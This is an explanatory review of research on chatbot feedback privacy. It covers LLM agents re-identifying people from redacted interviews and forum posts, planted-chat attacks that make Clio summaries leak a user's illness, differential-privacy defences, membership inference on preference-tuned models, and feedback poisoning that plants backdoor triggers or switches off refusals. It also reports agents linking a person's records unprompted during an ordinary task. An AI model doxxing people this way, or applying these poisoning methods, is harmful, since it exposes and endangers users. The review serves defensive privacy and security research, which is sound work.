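This problem is much older than chatbots. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, trace it back to Latanya Sweeney, who estimated in 2000 that postcode, sex and date of birth together uniquely identify about 87% of the US population. Two sexes and 80 years of birthdays give 58,400 combinations, so in a postcode area of 10,000 people most residents have a unique combination. Researchers exploited this by linking a Massachusetts hospital database without names to a public voter list with names.

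Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, showed that people's tastes can identify them too. Netflix had published the film ratings of 500,000 subscribers without their names. Their algorithm scored every record by how well it matched the few ratings an attacker might know about someone. Between two and eight ratings could be enough, even if the dates were two weeks off and some ratings were wrong, because hardly any two subscribers had similar histories. They used public reviews on the Internet Movie Database to find the Netflix records of known users, which contained hints about those users' politics. AOL's release of supposedly anonymous search logs in 2006 led to similar privacy breaches because people's queries described their own lives.

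These attacks took expertise and a lot of work. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, repeated them with AI agents, language models that can use tools such as web search or run code. In the Netflix test, an agent received two slightly wrong ratings and had to find the matching record among 1,000. GPT-5 succeeded 79% of the time, Claude 4.5 53%, and the 2008 method 56% to 60%. For the AOL test, the researchers picked 40 search histories out of about 1.6 million that looked promising because they kept mentioning the same places, jobs or interests. An agent identified ten people whom the researchers could confirm from public records. Because the histories were selected this way, the result is weak evidence about the average AOL user.

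Agents can also identify people when nobody has asked them to. Ko and colleagues gave agents an ordinary business question and two small tables with one person in common. Claude 4.5 linked that person's records in 77% of cases and GPT-5 in 13%. An employee who uses an agent to look for patterns in user feedback could therefore identify someone by accident.

### Finding scientists and forum users

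In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 partly redacted interviews that an AI had conducted with professionals about how they use AI at work. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) examined the 125 interviews with scientists. A language model picked out 24 that discussed published work, and a second model with web search looked for matching publications. The second model rated seven matches as high-confidence, and Li accepted six after comparing the interviews with the publications herself.

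If a matched publication has five authors, any of them could be the speaker, but some of Li's matches were theses, which have only one author. Each attempt cost less than 50 cents and took about four minutes. These figures matter legally because, under the GDPR, whether a text is anonymous depends partly on the cost and time of identifying someone.

Li told Anthropic about the problem a day after the release. The company replied that participants had agreed to have their raw transcripts published and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". It clarified the dataset's description but left the interviews online.

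Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tried to identify 33 of the same scientists, all of whom had talked about past research. Their agent named 11 people and either refused or gave no answer for the other 22. The researchers judged nine of the names correct, but neither they nor Li had a list of participants to check against. Both studies also started with the interviews most likely to allow identification. Li's six matches are about 5% of all 125 scientists, and the nine here are about 7%.

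To get results they could check, Lermen and colleagues studied 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. They summarised each user's posts and removed names, links and other direct identifiers. An agent with web search identified 226 of the users (67%) and named the wrong person for 25. The agent cost between one and four dollars per person.

In a larger test, the researchers tried to find the people behind 987 LinkedIn profiles among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. One language model summarised each account, a search step shortlisted the most similar ones, and other models compared the candidates and estimated how likely each match was to be correct. When the researchers limited the matches they accepted so that 99% were correct, the method found 45% of the people, compared with 0.1% for an adapted version of the Netflix method.

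People who link their forum account to their LinkedIn profile probably make less effort to hide than most, so these rates are likely too high for users who want to stay anonymous. The rates also depend heavily on the amount of text. In another test, Lermen and colleagues split the posts of 9,781 Reddit users between a general film forum and several specialised ones, and tried to match the halves using only the films each person discussed. At a setting where 90% of matches were correct, they found 3% of the users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

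### AgentDoxx and its tests of defences

Wen and Li wanted interviews like Anthropic's, but in which they knew each person's identity. They found 822 people who had introduced themselves on a Reddit forum where users invite questions and had linked to web pages about their work. For each person, a language model used facts from those pages to write an invented interview about AI at work, modelled on Anthropic's. The researchers then removed names and other direct identifiers. Human judges shown 50 of these interviews mixed with 50 real ones classified them correctly 49% of the time, which is no better than guessing.

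The researchers tested 15 configurations of language models, most of them with web search, and blocked results from the forum where they had found the people. The five best configurations named the right person in 47% to 48% of interviews. Two of these ran on models anyone can download, so a refusal policy at one AI company would not stop a determined attacker. Without web search, three downloadable models still identified 15% to 28% of the people from what they had learned in training.

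The models' confidence was a good guide to which names were correct. For six of the configurations with search, between 18% and 45% of all proposed names were correct, compared with 89% to 97% of those marked as high or very high confidence. An attacker could therefore work around a success rate below half by running thousands of transcripts through such a model and keeping only the confident answers.

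On average, a configuration confidently and correctly named 51% of the professors but only 6% of the actors. Professors have public pages that list their employer, research area and publications, while an actor shares each film credit with a large cast.

Wen and Li also tested all 1,250 of Anthropic's real interviews. They accepted a match only if the same person came up in at least three of four runs, with high confidence in at least two. They found matches for 43 people, or 3.4%. Nobody outside Anthropic can confirm those names, and the procedure may have missed others. Still, the gap between 3.4% and the synthetic test's 48% suggests that the synthetic result depends heavily on choosing people with a public presence.

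The defence tests used 143 of the synthetic interviews, all of which at least one configuration had solved before. Success rates therefore start much higher than in the main experiment. The averages cover 12 configurations:

| Defence | Text changed | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.1% |
| Masking names and similar entities | 0.42% | 62.0% |
| Masking, then paraphrasing | 1.50% | 45.9% |
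| Removing passages that a trained model flags as identifying | 2.64% | 35.1% |
| Replacing identifying details with false ones | 0.85% | 34.2% |
| Instructing the agent to protect privacy | 0% | 21.6% |

Organisations usually mask names before releasing text, but this did little to prevent identification here. At least one configuration still identified the person in 85.3% of the interviews. Kimi K3, a downloadable model, achieved the same rate on its own, so an attacker would not need to try several models. The researchers had already removed people's names, so the masking software mostly found places and organisations. It left in phrases such as a description of someone's role next to a project and a time period.

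False details cut average accuracy by more than half, and every configuration failed on 44 of the 143 interviews. Some models detected that the new details contradicted the rest, treated them as transcription errors and still identified the right person. False details can also damage the data. Changing Maria's job from nurse to librarian would leave the medical question intact, but changing her transplant to a broken leg would make any answer useless for training. False details may also point to a real person who had nothing to do with the conversation.

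The privacy instruction produced the lowest average, but it affected what the agents wrote more than what they looked up. The subject's name appeared in search results for 77% of attempts without the instruction and 44% with it, while correct answers fell much more. When agents declined to name anyone, their searches had already turned up the subject's name in 37% of attempts, and their answers still described the person in some detail in 58%. One Gemini model never gave a correct name, yet its searches had found the right person in 62% of the interviews. In such cases, someone with access to the search log could find the name there. The instruction also helps only if the person running the agent includes it. A company could add it to its own analysis tools, but an attacker with a downloaded model would leave it out.

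Removing the details that could identify a speaker works better than removing names, provided that the software can find those details. In *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, Li, Wen and Li (2026) used 53 of Anthropic's real interviews in which an agent had already identified someone. After ordinary masking, three different agents still identified between 26 and 40 of the 53. The researchers then had a language model search the web for details that could identify each speaker and rewrite only those passages. After this, the agents identified between zero and seven, and the interviews kept 72% to 76% of the information a researcher would want. To use this method, an AI company would first have to try to re-identify the speaker in each text, which would be expensive for millions of chats.

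### How far the results apply to rated chats

Most chats give an attacker much less information than the interviews in AgentDoxx, where each person gives about 800 words of answers to questions that start with their job. In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) found that the user's side had a median length of 45 words in a large collection of real chatbot conversations. But users can still share a long conversation when they submit a rating, and feedback on Gemini can include a whole day of conversations.

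The experiment closest to ordinary chats was small. Ko and colleagues started with 1,916 ChatGPT sessions, had a language model select 30 that contained private matters, and masked the names, email addresses and file paths. An agent with web access read all 30 together and correctly named one person by combining an affiliation, a research topic, a rough location and the dates of events. Most of the other conversations narrowed the search only to a broad group. The researchers could confirm the name because that person's logs came from a group of at most 12 possible users. Detaching feedback from accounts would make it harder to combine details this way, since an attacker would not know which conversations belonged to the same person.

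The subjects in most of these experiments also had information about them online that an agent could find. Many chatbot users don't, so a stranger would have little chance of identifying them from a redacted question about potassium. An acquaintance, such as Maria's neighbour, would not need online information to identify the user. None of these experiments tested identification by acquaintances, so their results may understate the risk from people who already know the user.

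All of these methods require access to the text. Unless Maria's feedback leaks, only employees, contractors and people who obtain it through a court or by theft could run an agent on it.

The company that runs the chatbot already has the text, as well as other conversations it can link to named accounts. Pham and colleagues tested whether this is enough to link an anonymous chat to its author. They converted each conversation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then matched anonymous chats to the most similar chats from known users. They set the threshold so that at most 10% of people with no earlier chats on record would get a false match. At that setting, they correctly linked at least one conversation for 50% to 75% of about 30 programmers, who probably kept returning to the same projects. For users of a general chatbot, the figure was at most about 10%.

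Such matches are unreliable for general users. If 1,000 people with earlier chats and 1,000 without sent anonymous messages, the method would correctly link about 100 people from the first group and falsely link up to 100 from the second. It would be more useful for narrowing a list of suspects than for naming someone. But rewriting the chats to remove identifiers and disguise the author's style barely changed the success rate. Users whose feedback has been detached from their accounts therefore depend partly on the company keeping its promise not to relink them.

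## Experiments on leaks from aggregated and trained-on feedback

In most of the experiments above, whoever tried to identify a speaker could read the text. A company can instead publish only summaries of large groups of conversations, or release only the model it trained on them. Both options hide most people's words, but researchers have shown that an outsider can sometimes learn of one person's illness from a group summary, or tell from a model whether its developer trained it on a particular rated answer.

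### How Clio turns chats into summaries

Anthropic built a system called Clio to study how people use Claude without having staff read their conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. A small model reads each chat and answers a question about it, such as what the user wanted. Its instructions tell it to leave out private information. Maria's chat might become "The user asked whether a high potassium level is dangerous after a kidney transplant."
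2. Clio groups together descriptions with similar meanings.
3. It discards any group with too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A larger model reads a sample of the descriptions in each remaining group and writes a title and a two-sentence summary, again without private information. Maria's chat might end up in a group titled "Explain blood test results".
5. Another model rates each summary from 1 (identifies a person) to 5 (identifies nobody), and Clio removes the ones that fail.

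Tamkin and colleagues put the cost at about $49 per 100,000 conversations. A company can therefore afford to run Clio on millions of chats.

Clio can also help developers improve guardrails by showing which harmless requests their filters flag, even if no user gives feedback. The researchers had Claude rate how harmful each chat was, then compared the average rating for each group of chats with how often Anthropic's safety classifiers had flagged chats in that group. The classifiers had wrongly flagged many chats about job applications, network security and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters, and had missed many requests to translate sexually explicit text.

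However, Clio has fewer privacy protections when Anthropic uses it for safety. In these runs, Anthropic leaves out the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results back to accounts. The runs most likely to change a guardrail are therefore less private than research runs.

Anthropic measured the privacy of the research version on 5,000 conversations, using a model to rate the text at each stage. About 10% of the raw chats scored 1 or 2, which Anthropic counts as private, compared with about 1.5% of the short descriptions. Almost all the finished summaries scored 5, and none scored 3 or below. To check the rater, the researchers inserted invented private details, such as names and addresses, into about half of a set of real summaries. The rater classified 98% of these 1,237 examples correctly.

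Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data*, a help page for users, cites this kind of testing as confirmation that Clio's outputs "contain no identifiable private information". The tests are good evidence that Clio rarely names anyone when people use Claude normally, but they did not include anyone trying to make Clio leak private information.

### How planted chats can expose one person

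*Cliopatra* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) showed that an outsider can make a Clio summary reveal a particular user's illness. The attacker submits chats that resemble the target's, so that Clio groups them together, and words them to influence how the models describe the group. The target's chat is the only one in the group that mentions a real illness, so an illness in the summary almost certainly belongs to the target.

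The minimum group size does not prevent this. Suppose that Clio requires 50 chats per group and an attacker plants 49 that resemble Maria's. If her chat joins them, the group reaches 50 and Clio summarises it; otherwise, Clio discards it. The attacker wrote the other 49 chats and knows what they contain, so the rule does not hide Maria's chat among those of strangers. With a minimum of 500, the attacker would have to plant 499 chats, but the attack would work the same way. Clio also sets a minimum number of accounts, so the attacker would need Sybil accounts as well.

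The researchers ran the attack on their own copy of Clio, not on Anthropic's live system. They used 1,000 real conversations from WildChat, a public collection, and added 100 invented medical chats as targets. Each target mentioned a person's age, gender, symptoms and one of 47 illnesses. The attacker knew the age, the gender, one symptom and the list of possible illnesses. The Claude version of the copy used a newer model in place of one of Clio's originals, which Anthropic had retired. The researchers also tried three families of downloadable models.

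For comparison, they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to guess each illness from the same facts without the summaries. It was right for 22% of the targets. The table shows the attack's results when the attacker knew one symptom.

| Models running Clio | Planted chats grouped with the target | Illness correct, using a language model to read the summaries | Illness correct, using a simple text search | Illness correct, using a text search and never guessing |
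|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 89% | 81% | 71% | 64% |
| Gemma | 46% | 44% | 37% | 19% |
| Llama | 52% | 42% | 37% | 20% |
| Claude | 43% | 39% | 34% | 17% |

The last column best measures what leaked. In the other versions, an attacker who found nothing useful in the summaries guessed, and for Claude about half of the text search's correct answers came from such guesses. The cautious version in the last column gave no answer in those cases. It answered for only 17 of the 100 Claude targets but was right every time. This makes it more dangerous for the people it exposes, since the attacker knows the answer is reliable.

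The attack becomes much harder as the number of conversations grows, because the planted chats are less likely to end up in the target's group. In tests on new targets with Claude models and an attacker who knew five symptoms, the cautious version of the attack abstained on 74% of targets at 1,000 chats, 92% at 10,000 and 98% at 100,000. It was still right whenever it answered, so it exposed 2% of targets at 100,000 chats.

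These results suggest that summaries of feedback could be riskier than summaries of ordinary use. Few users rate answers, and a company might study only the thumbs-downs on refusals about health. That pool could be closer in size to the 1,000-chat test than to the 100,000-chat one, and an attacker could add each chat to it with just one extra click. The researchers did not test this case.

The researchers gave the rating model that performs Clio's final check 163 summaries from which the attack had extracted an illness. It rejected none of them and gave more than half the top score. This is compatible with the 98% accuracy Anthropic measured, because Anthropic's test included obvious identifiers, such as names, while these summaries combined ordinary facts. Under the rater's instructions, even a description of a user's suicidal thoughts gets a 5, because it does not say who the user is. That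 makes sense if the reader knows nothing about the person, but this attacker has already picked a target.

Human reviewers might not catch the leak either. In a disguised version of the attack, the summary looked like an ordinary request that happened to mention the illness. With Claude models, this version abstained on 75% of targets, compared with 74% for the undisguised version.

The invented chats probably made the attack easier, because each one included the person's age, gender, symptoms and medical history in a single message. Many real users reveal less, and Maria's message doesn't include her age or gender. The researchers also tried the attack on invented requests for programming help and recovered a secret access key from 56% of them, but those requests included an instruction to keep the key exactly as written.

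### Anthropic's reply and the outside audit

Annamalai and colleagues reported the problem to Anthropic before publishing. Anthropic questioned how feasible the attack was but acknowledged the overall risk. It said it was exploring better filtering of sensitive content and tighter limits on who could use Clio.

In August 2026, however, Anthropic announced that it had opened Clio, by then renamed Anthropic Insights, to some outsiders. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which researchers at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, designed their own studies, each covering about 250,000 conversations. They received only group summaries and counts, which Anthropic also published.

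Anthropic hired a privacy lab at Imperial College London to test the results. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), the lab had two weeks, the summaries and $1,000 in Claude credits. It did not re-identify anyone, but it linked one group to a popular open-source software tool because its summary repeated distinctive phrases from the tool. Anthropic did not count this as a privacy violation, since many unrelated people used the tool, but it plans to raise the minimum group sizes substantially.

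The lab's audit examined finished summaries, so unlike the *Cliopatra* experiment, it could not test planted chats. The lab identified no one, which is good evidence that a stranger would learn little about individuals from these particular summaries, but almost no evidence about what an attacker could learn by planting chats beforehand.

Anthropic considered that attacker and concluded that the effort would be "far out of proportion to the reward". It publishes the dates a study covers only afterwards, so an outsider would have to plant chats without knowing the dates or the research question. The chats would then have to be selected in random sampling and pass both automated and human review.

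Sampling is probably the biggest obstacle for an attacker. If a study included one conversation in every thousand, an attacker would need to plant about 49,000 chats to get 49 into the sample, and Maria's own chat would still have only a one in a thousand chance of being included. Planting extra chats can also reduce the attacker's chance of success, because Clio writes each summary from a sample of the group. In the researchers' copy, which sampled 50 chats, the target's chat would have only a 5% chance of being sampled if the attacker had planted 1,000 chats in the group.

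Annamalai and colleagues replied that the audit does not rule out their attack, because outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's design in advance, and publishing the results gives others a reason to try. They also pointed to Anthropic's own reports of people using Claude through large numbers of accounts. So attackers on this scale exist, although Anthropic catches at least some of them. Tamkin and colleagues had earlier described how Clio helped Anthropic find and ban a network of automated accounts producing spam.

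Anthropic is probably right that few people would go to this much trouble to learn a random user's illness. The attack is more plausible against a public figure, or in a small study whose design someone has leaked. The disagreement about what counts as a leak is also smaller than it might seem. The instructions for Clio's models mention names, locations and contact details but not illnesses, but Anthropic's newer list of harms includes inferring that a particular person has a serious medical condition.

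Counts can also reveal information about individual conversations. Anthropic gives the example of a group of 100 conversations in which 70% show low frustration and 29% medium. Even if Clio suppresses the high-frustration category because it is too small, anyone can work out that it contains one conversation. Anthropic treats this as a problem only if it leads to a disclosure about an identifiable person or group.

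### Summaries with added noise

Clio relies on language models to follow its privacy instructions. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar system built at Google that uses differential privacy, so its guarantee holds even if a model ignores its instructions. Kairouz co-wrote both this paper and *Cliopatra*, so he had an interest in showing that Clio's approach falls short.

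Urania groups chats by meaning, as Clio does, but adds random noise when choosing the centres of the groups and counting their members. For each sampled chat, a model then chooses up to five keywords from a fixed list of about 200. Urania counts how often each keyword occurs in a group, adds noise to the counts, and gives only the top keywords to the model that writes the summary. That model receives neither the chats nor descriptions of them, so a planted chat can at most change which keywords rank highest.

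Suppose 40 chats in a group get the keyword "blood test" and only Maria's gets "transplant". At the strictest setting the Google team tested, the noise changes each count by about five on average. The counts might come out as 43 and 4, or as 37 and −2. Someone who saw a count of 4 for "transplant" could not tell whether the true number was one or zero.

A number called epsilon controls the amount of noise, with lower values giving stronger protection. To see how much detail this costs, Liu and colleagues checked how many of the topics found by a simplified copy of Clio also appeared in Urania's summaries:

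| Protection | Epsilon for grouping | Epsilon for keywords | Topics that Urania also found |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 91% |
| Very low | 10 | 5 | 72% |
| Low | 8 | 4 | 46% |
| Medium | 4 | 2 | 27% |
| High | 2 | 1 | 8% |

The number of groups fell from about 3,700 at the very low setting to 300 at the high one. The first small increase in protection removed 11% of the summaries but 36% of the topic coverage, so some kinds of conversation probably disappeared, though the researchers could not tell which ones.

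Keywords also lose detail. When a user asked whether the chatbot spoke Russian, the simplified Clio filed the chat under "Russian Language Support and Communication". Urania filed it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology", probably because "Russian" was not on the keyword list.

This is a serious drawback for a company trying to fix its guardrails. If a filter were wrongly blocking a few dozen transplant patients, Urania might show only a large group of health questions. A better keyword list would help, but some of the loss is unavoidable, since a summary that changes noticeably because of a few people reveals something about them.

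Language models that compared the two kinds of summary preferred Urania's 62% to 70% of the time. That is weak evidence of quality, because both kinds averaged below 1.4 out of 5 when a model scored them separately. Liu and colleagues suspected that human judges would be more likely to notice the missing detail. Google has nevertheless used Urania on real data. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM image generation and editing?* (2026) applies it to what people ask Google's models to draw or edit.

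Urania's own leak test was too easy to pass to be strong evidence that it protects privacy. The researchers hid one sensitive chat among 99 ordinary ones and tried to detect it from the summaries. They scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against the simplified Clio, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection.

Annamalai and colleagues gave a version of Urania a harder test by running their attack on it. Against Clio, the cautious attack was always right when it answered. Against Urania with an epsilon of 25, it was right only 15% to 51% of the time, depending on the models, because the noise often put an unrelated illness into the summary. With an epsilon of 50, accuracy rose to between 58% and 100%. Both epsilon values give much weaker privacy protection than a real system should, and the researchers helped the attacker by putting every possible illness on the keyword list, so Urania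 would probably do better in practice.

Urania's guarantee covers a single conversation. If Maria discussed her kidney in a dozen chats, their combined effect on the summaries would be larger and her protection weaker. The guarantee also covers only what the company publishes, and the company still holds the original chats. *SHIP* (2026) compares a newer differentially private method with several baselines, including Urania.

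### Detecting a rating in a trained model

Even if a company publishes no summaries, it may release a model trained on feedback. Feng, Kasa and colleagues (2024), in *Exposing Privacy Gaps*, studied whether someone could use such a model for membership inference, which means testing whether a given record was in its training data. Here a record is a message $x$, the answer a person preferred, $y_w$, and the one they rejected, $y_l$. The attack compares the tuned model with the original:

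$$\Delta=\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_w\mid x)}-\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_l\mid x)}.$$

Preference tuning changes these same ratios. If training on Maria's choice tripled the probability of her preferred answer and halved that of the refusal, Δ would be 3 − 0.5 = 2.5. For a similar question that was not in the training data, the ratios might be 1.3 and 0.9, which gives a Δ of 0.4. The attacker picks a cutoff and concludes that records with a Δ above it were in the training data.

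How well the attack works depends heavily on the training method. Feng and colleagues tuned seven models on pairs of answers from the programming site Stack Overflow. On the same 0.5-to-1 scale, the attack scored between 0.90 and 0.93 with DPO, but between 0.52 and 0.54 with a separate reward model, which is barely better than guessing. DPO leaks more because it trains the chatbot on the rated answers themselves, while the other method uses them only to train the reward model.

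The attack's success also depends on the task. When the researchers trained models to write positive film reviews, the attack scored only 0.56 against a DPO version of Mistral-7B, which has 7 billion parameters. The model learned this simple task quickly and had little need to memorise examples. The attack worked better on smaller models, scoring 0.77 against the smallest.

Feng and colleagues did not test KTO, which learns from single thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Like DPO, KTO trains the chatbot directly on rated answers, so it probably shares DPO's weakness. If so, the method best suited to ordinary users' feedback is also one of the less private ones.

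The practical risk to Maria is still small. An attacker would need the full text of her message and both answers, so the attack could not reveal her potassium level to someone who didn't already know it. The attacker would also need the original model and the exact probabilities that both models give to each answer. People can get these for downloadable models, but usually not for a commercial chatbot. The same test could help someone who had opted out of training check whether a developer had trained on her conversation anyway.

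Later studies have extended this work in several directions:

- *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026) tests whether an attacker can work out which of two answers a person preferred. It compares the attack with guesses from a model that never saw the ratings, since anyone might guess that people prefer a helpful answer. This matters legally because the EU's Court of Justice treats an opinion as information about the person who holds it.
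- *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) repeats Feng and colleagues' attack on models trained with DPO. Adding differential privacy to the training did not sufficiently stop it. Training on artificial preference data, generated with differential privacy, reduced the attack to almost random guessing.
- *Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization* (2026) counts a record as training data only if the model actually trained on it during the run. This is a sensible definition for user feedback, since companies store many conversations that they never use.
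- *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (2025) studies training in which a program checks whether answers are correct. Such training uses no preference data, so an attacker cannot look for a gap between preferred and rejected answers.

### When a model repeats its training data

A model that repeated users' conversations would be a more serious problem, because an attacker would not need to have the text already. Pappu, Porter and colleagues studied this at Google using code-completion models (*Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion*, 2024). They gave a model the beginning of a training example and checked whether it produced a near-copy of the rest. To rule out lucky guesses, they counted an example as memorised only if a second model that had not trained on it failed to do the same.

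The researchers generated 6,554 programming examples. They inserted invented file paths containing personal details, such as a person's name and project, into 1,489 of them. They labelled these examples as good answers, so training encouraged the models to learn them.

The results depended on where in the process the developer used the data:

- Models rarely memorised examples that the developer had used only to train the reward model. The reward model passes on a score, not the text.
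- Direct preference learning made memorisation more likely. The team tested a relative of DPO called IPO.
- When a model had memorised an example during ordinary fine-tuning, which trains it to imitate examples, it usually still remembered it after preference tuning.

A developer can therefore reduce the risk by using sensitive feedback only to train a reward model. But some developers, such as Meta's social chat team, also use feedback to help choose conversations for further training. If the model learns to imitate those conversations, it is more likely to memorise them.

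In the preference-tuning formulas above, the model learns to produce the answer, not the user's message. Maria's details are in her message, so this training does not directly teach the model to repeat them unless the chatbot's answer also includes them, for example by beginning "Because you had a kidney transplant three weeks ago".

The more recent *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) suggests that tests like Pappu and colleagues' may miss some memorisation. It shows that downloadable models readily reproduce data from fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The paper compares texts by meaning and estimates that looking for near-identical wording would have missed at least 90% of the extractable data. Another model trained on the extracted data recovered a meaningful part of the original's performance.

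For privacy, though, a match in meaning can be harmless. If a model produced a question about potassium after a kidney transplant but gave a level of 5.2, it would be close in meaning to Maria's message without revealing her result. Similarity in meaning is the better measure of how much of a company's training data a competitor could copy, but near-identical wording is a better test for leaks of exact details such as names and test results.

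## Experiments with deliberately misleading feedback

Even if a company keeps every conversation private, dishonest users could still change how its model behaves by giving misleading feedback. Researchers have tested this kind of poisoning since at least 2023. In some experiments the attacker can rewrite the training data, while in others they can only type a question and click a feedback button. A figure such as "0.5% of the data is enough" therefore means little without a description of what the attacker can do.

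### One user with prompts and ratings

Suppose someone wants a chatbot to tell people like Maria that a potassium level of 5.9 is harmless. They would first have to get the model to say this, then click thumbs-up on the response. Hillel and colleagues tested whether this can work.

It relies on an unwanted answer that the model gives some of the time. If the model never gives the answer, the attacker has nothing to reward, and if it always does, a reward has nothing left to change. The invented numbers used above to explain KTO show how much this matters. In that example, a thumbs-up on an answer with probability $p$ raised its log-odds by $0.25(1-p)$. But the attacker gets to reward the answer in only a fraction $p$ of his attempts, so his average gain per attempt is

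$$0.25\,p(1-p).$$

The gain is largest, at 0.0625 per attempt, when the model gives the unwanted answer half the time. That is about 25 times the gain when the model gives it 1% or 99% of the time. The researchers' prompts came fairly close to 50%, producing the unwanted answer in 43% of replies from GPT-5, 47% from Qwen and 68% from Zephyr. The researchers used GPT-5 only to check that a stronger model would respond in the same way. They ran the training experiments on Qwen and Zephyr, two 7-billion-parameter models that anyone can download.

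Honest users would never type the attacker's prompts, so the attack matters only if it also changes the model's answers to normal questions. This can happen because the attacker's prompts are about the same subject as the normal questions, and what a model learns from one question can carry over to similar ones.

For the main experiments, the researchers built sets of 2,000 rated answers. A simulated attacker supplied 200 answers in each set, and the rest came from a public research dataset that represented honest users. The researchers then trained Zephyr with KTO and asked it to choose between a true and a false statement and to answer open questions.

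| What the attacker promoted | Chosen in multiple-choice tests | Given in open answers |
|---|---|---|
| An invented animal, as if it were real | 5% before, 51% to 65% after | Mostly absent |
| False financial news | 34% before, 81% after | Mostly absent |
| Code that skips a security check | 53% after | 60% after |

The 65% came from attack prompts that stayed closer to the normal question. The model's score on a general knowledge test stayed almost the same, so a developer who looked only at such tests would miss the change.

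For false facts, answers to open questions are better evidence of the danger than choices between two statements, because people rarely ask a chatbot to make such a choice. In answer to open questions, the model mostly said what it had said before the attack. False facts reached 16% of these answers only in a preliminary test in which half of the 10,000 examples were malicious, and no single user could supply that share of a large company's feedback.

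The result for code is more worrying. The researchers suggest that the model could already write both safe and unsafe code, so the feedback only had to shift it from one to the other. Teaching it that a non-existent animal is real means overriding what it has learned. If this explanation is right, refusals may be more like code than like facts, since a model that refuses Maria's question can usually answer it. But the experiments did not include refusals, and developers also train models to refuse with many examples of their own, which probably makes refusals harder to change than a coding habit.

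Hillel and colleagues also gave the attacker direct access to the training data, so he could write the false answers himself. With the same share of malicious examples, the model then chose the falsehood in 97% of multiple-choice tests and stated it in 93% of open answers. Having to rely on the model's own replies therefore took away most of the ordinary user's influence over open answers, at least on this subject.

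The effect was also much weaker under DPO. The model gave the false answer in 11% of multiple-choice tests, compared with 65% under KTO, and in 5% of open answers. The paper calls the DPO and KTO results comparable, but the multiple-choice gap suggests that KTO, the method best suited to single thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, may also be easier to manipulate. One comparison on small models is too little to be sure.

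The paper's central claim is that a single user can change a model for everyone. The experiment used 200 ratings, which one person could certainly submit, but they made up a tenth of all the feedback. A tenth of the million-example set that Han and colleagues built at Meta would be 100,000 examples. The researchers also generated the ratings with a program and trained the models themselves. They did not try the attack on a commercial service, where the company might filter the feedback. They told major AI companies about the problem.

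### Prompts without ratings

Users may be able to influence training even if the company ignores their clicks. Some developers take prompts from users, have the model answer them, and use a reward model to score the answers. In *The Dark Side of Human Feedback*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2024) looked for prompts that exploit mistakes in the reward model. If a prompt leads to an insulting answer that the reward model wrongly scores as good, training makes such answers more likely.

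In one experiment, the attacker wanted the model to become abusive whenever someone mentioned a certain politician, and to behave normally otherwise. Researchers call such a hidden behaviour a backdoor, and the word or phrase that sets it off a trigger. Here the trigger was the politician's name, which many people use, so the victims would be ordinary users who happened to mention it.

The researchers trained Llama-2-7B, a Meta model from 2023, with 1% of the prompts coming from the attacker. They gave it toxic comments to respond to and measured the toxicity of its answers on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.254 with the politician's name and 0.078 without it. Before training, both averages were below 0.08.

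This looks like a strong effect from very few prompts, but poisoning more prompts did not make it stronger. The score with the name was 0.179 with 5% of the prompts poisoned and 0.217 with 50%. Because the attack worked best with the fewest poisoned prompts, part of its success may be due to chance. Results on smaller models were also uneven. In one test on a model with 2.7 billion parameters, the attack raised the score with the name from 0.200, after training on clean prompts, to 0.346. In a test on the smallest model, it raised the score only from 0.222 to 0.243.

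Chen and colleagues estimated that two to ten malicious users could supply 1% of the prompts, based on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, whose users contributed about 38 prompts each to sets of 4,000 to 20,000. If a company trained on a million prompts, an attacker would need about 270 accounts at that rate to supply 1%, or 10,000 prompts. The reward models in the experiment were simple classifiers of toxic or negative text. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a more accurate reward model would leave fewer mistakes to exploit and that commercial models might refuse many of the prompts.

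### Attackers who can change the data

Four studies from 2023 and 2024 tested stronger attackers, who could edit the comparisons between answers that developers use for preference tuning. Such an attacker could be a dishonest annotator or someone who tampers with a dataset before a developer downloads it. Most of the models were small and all are several generations old, so the studies are now mainly of historical interest, but they still give the clearest measurements of how much corrupted data it takes to weaken a model's safety training.

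In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) describe an attack in which an annotator adds a secret word to harmful requests and marks the more harmful answer as the better one. Anyone who knew the word could then switch off the finished model's refusals. Corrupting 0.5% of the data, or about 212 of some 42,500 comparisons, was enough to cut the reward model's accuracy at recognising the safer answer from 73% to about 43% when the word was present. At that level, it preferred the harmful answer slightly more often than the safer one. Without the word, its accuracy stayed at about 74%, so a normal test would not have revealed the attack.

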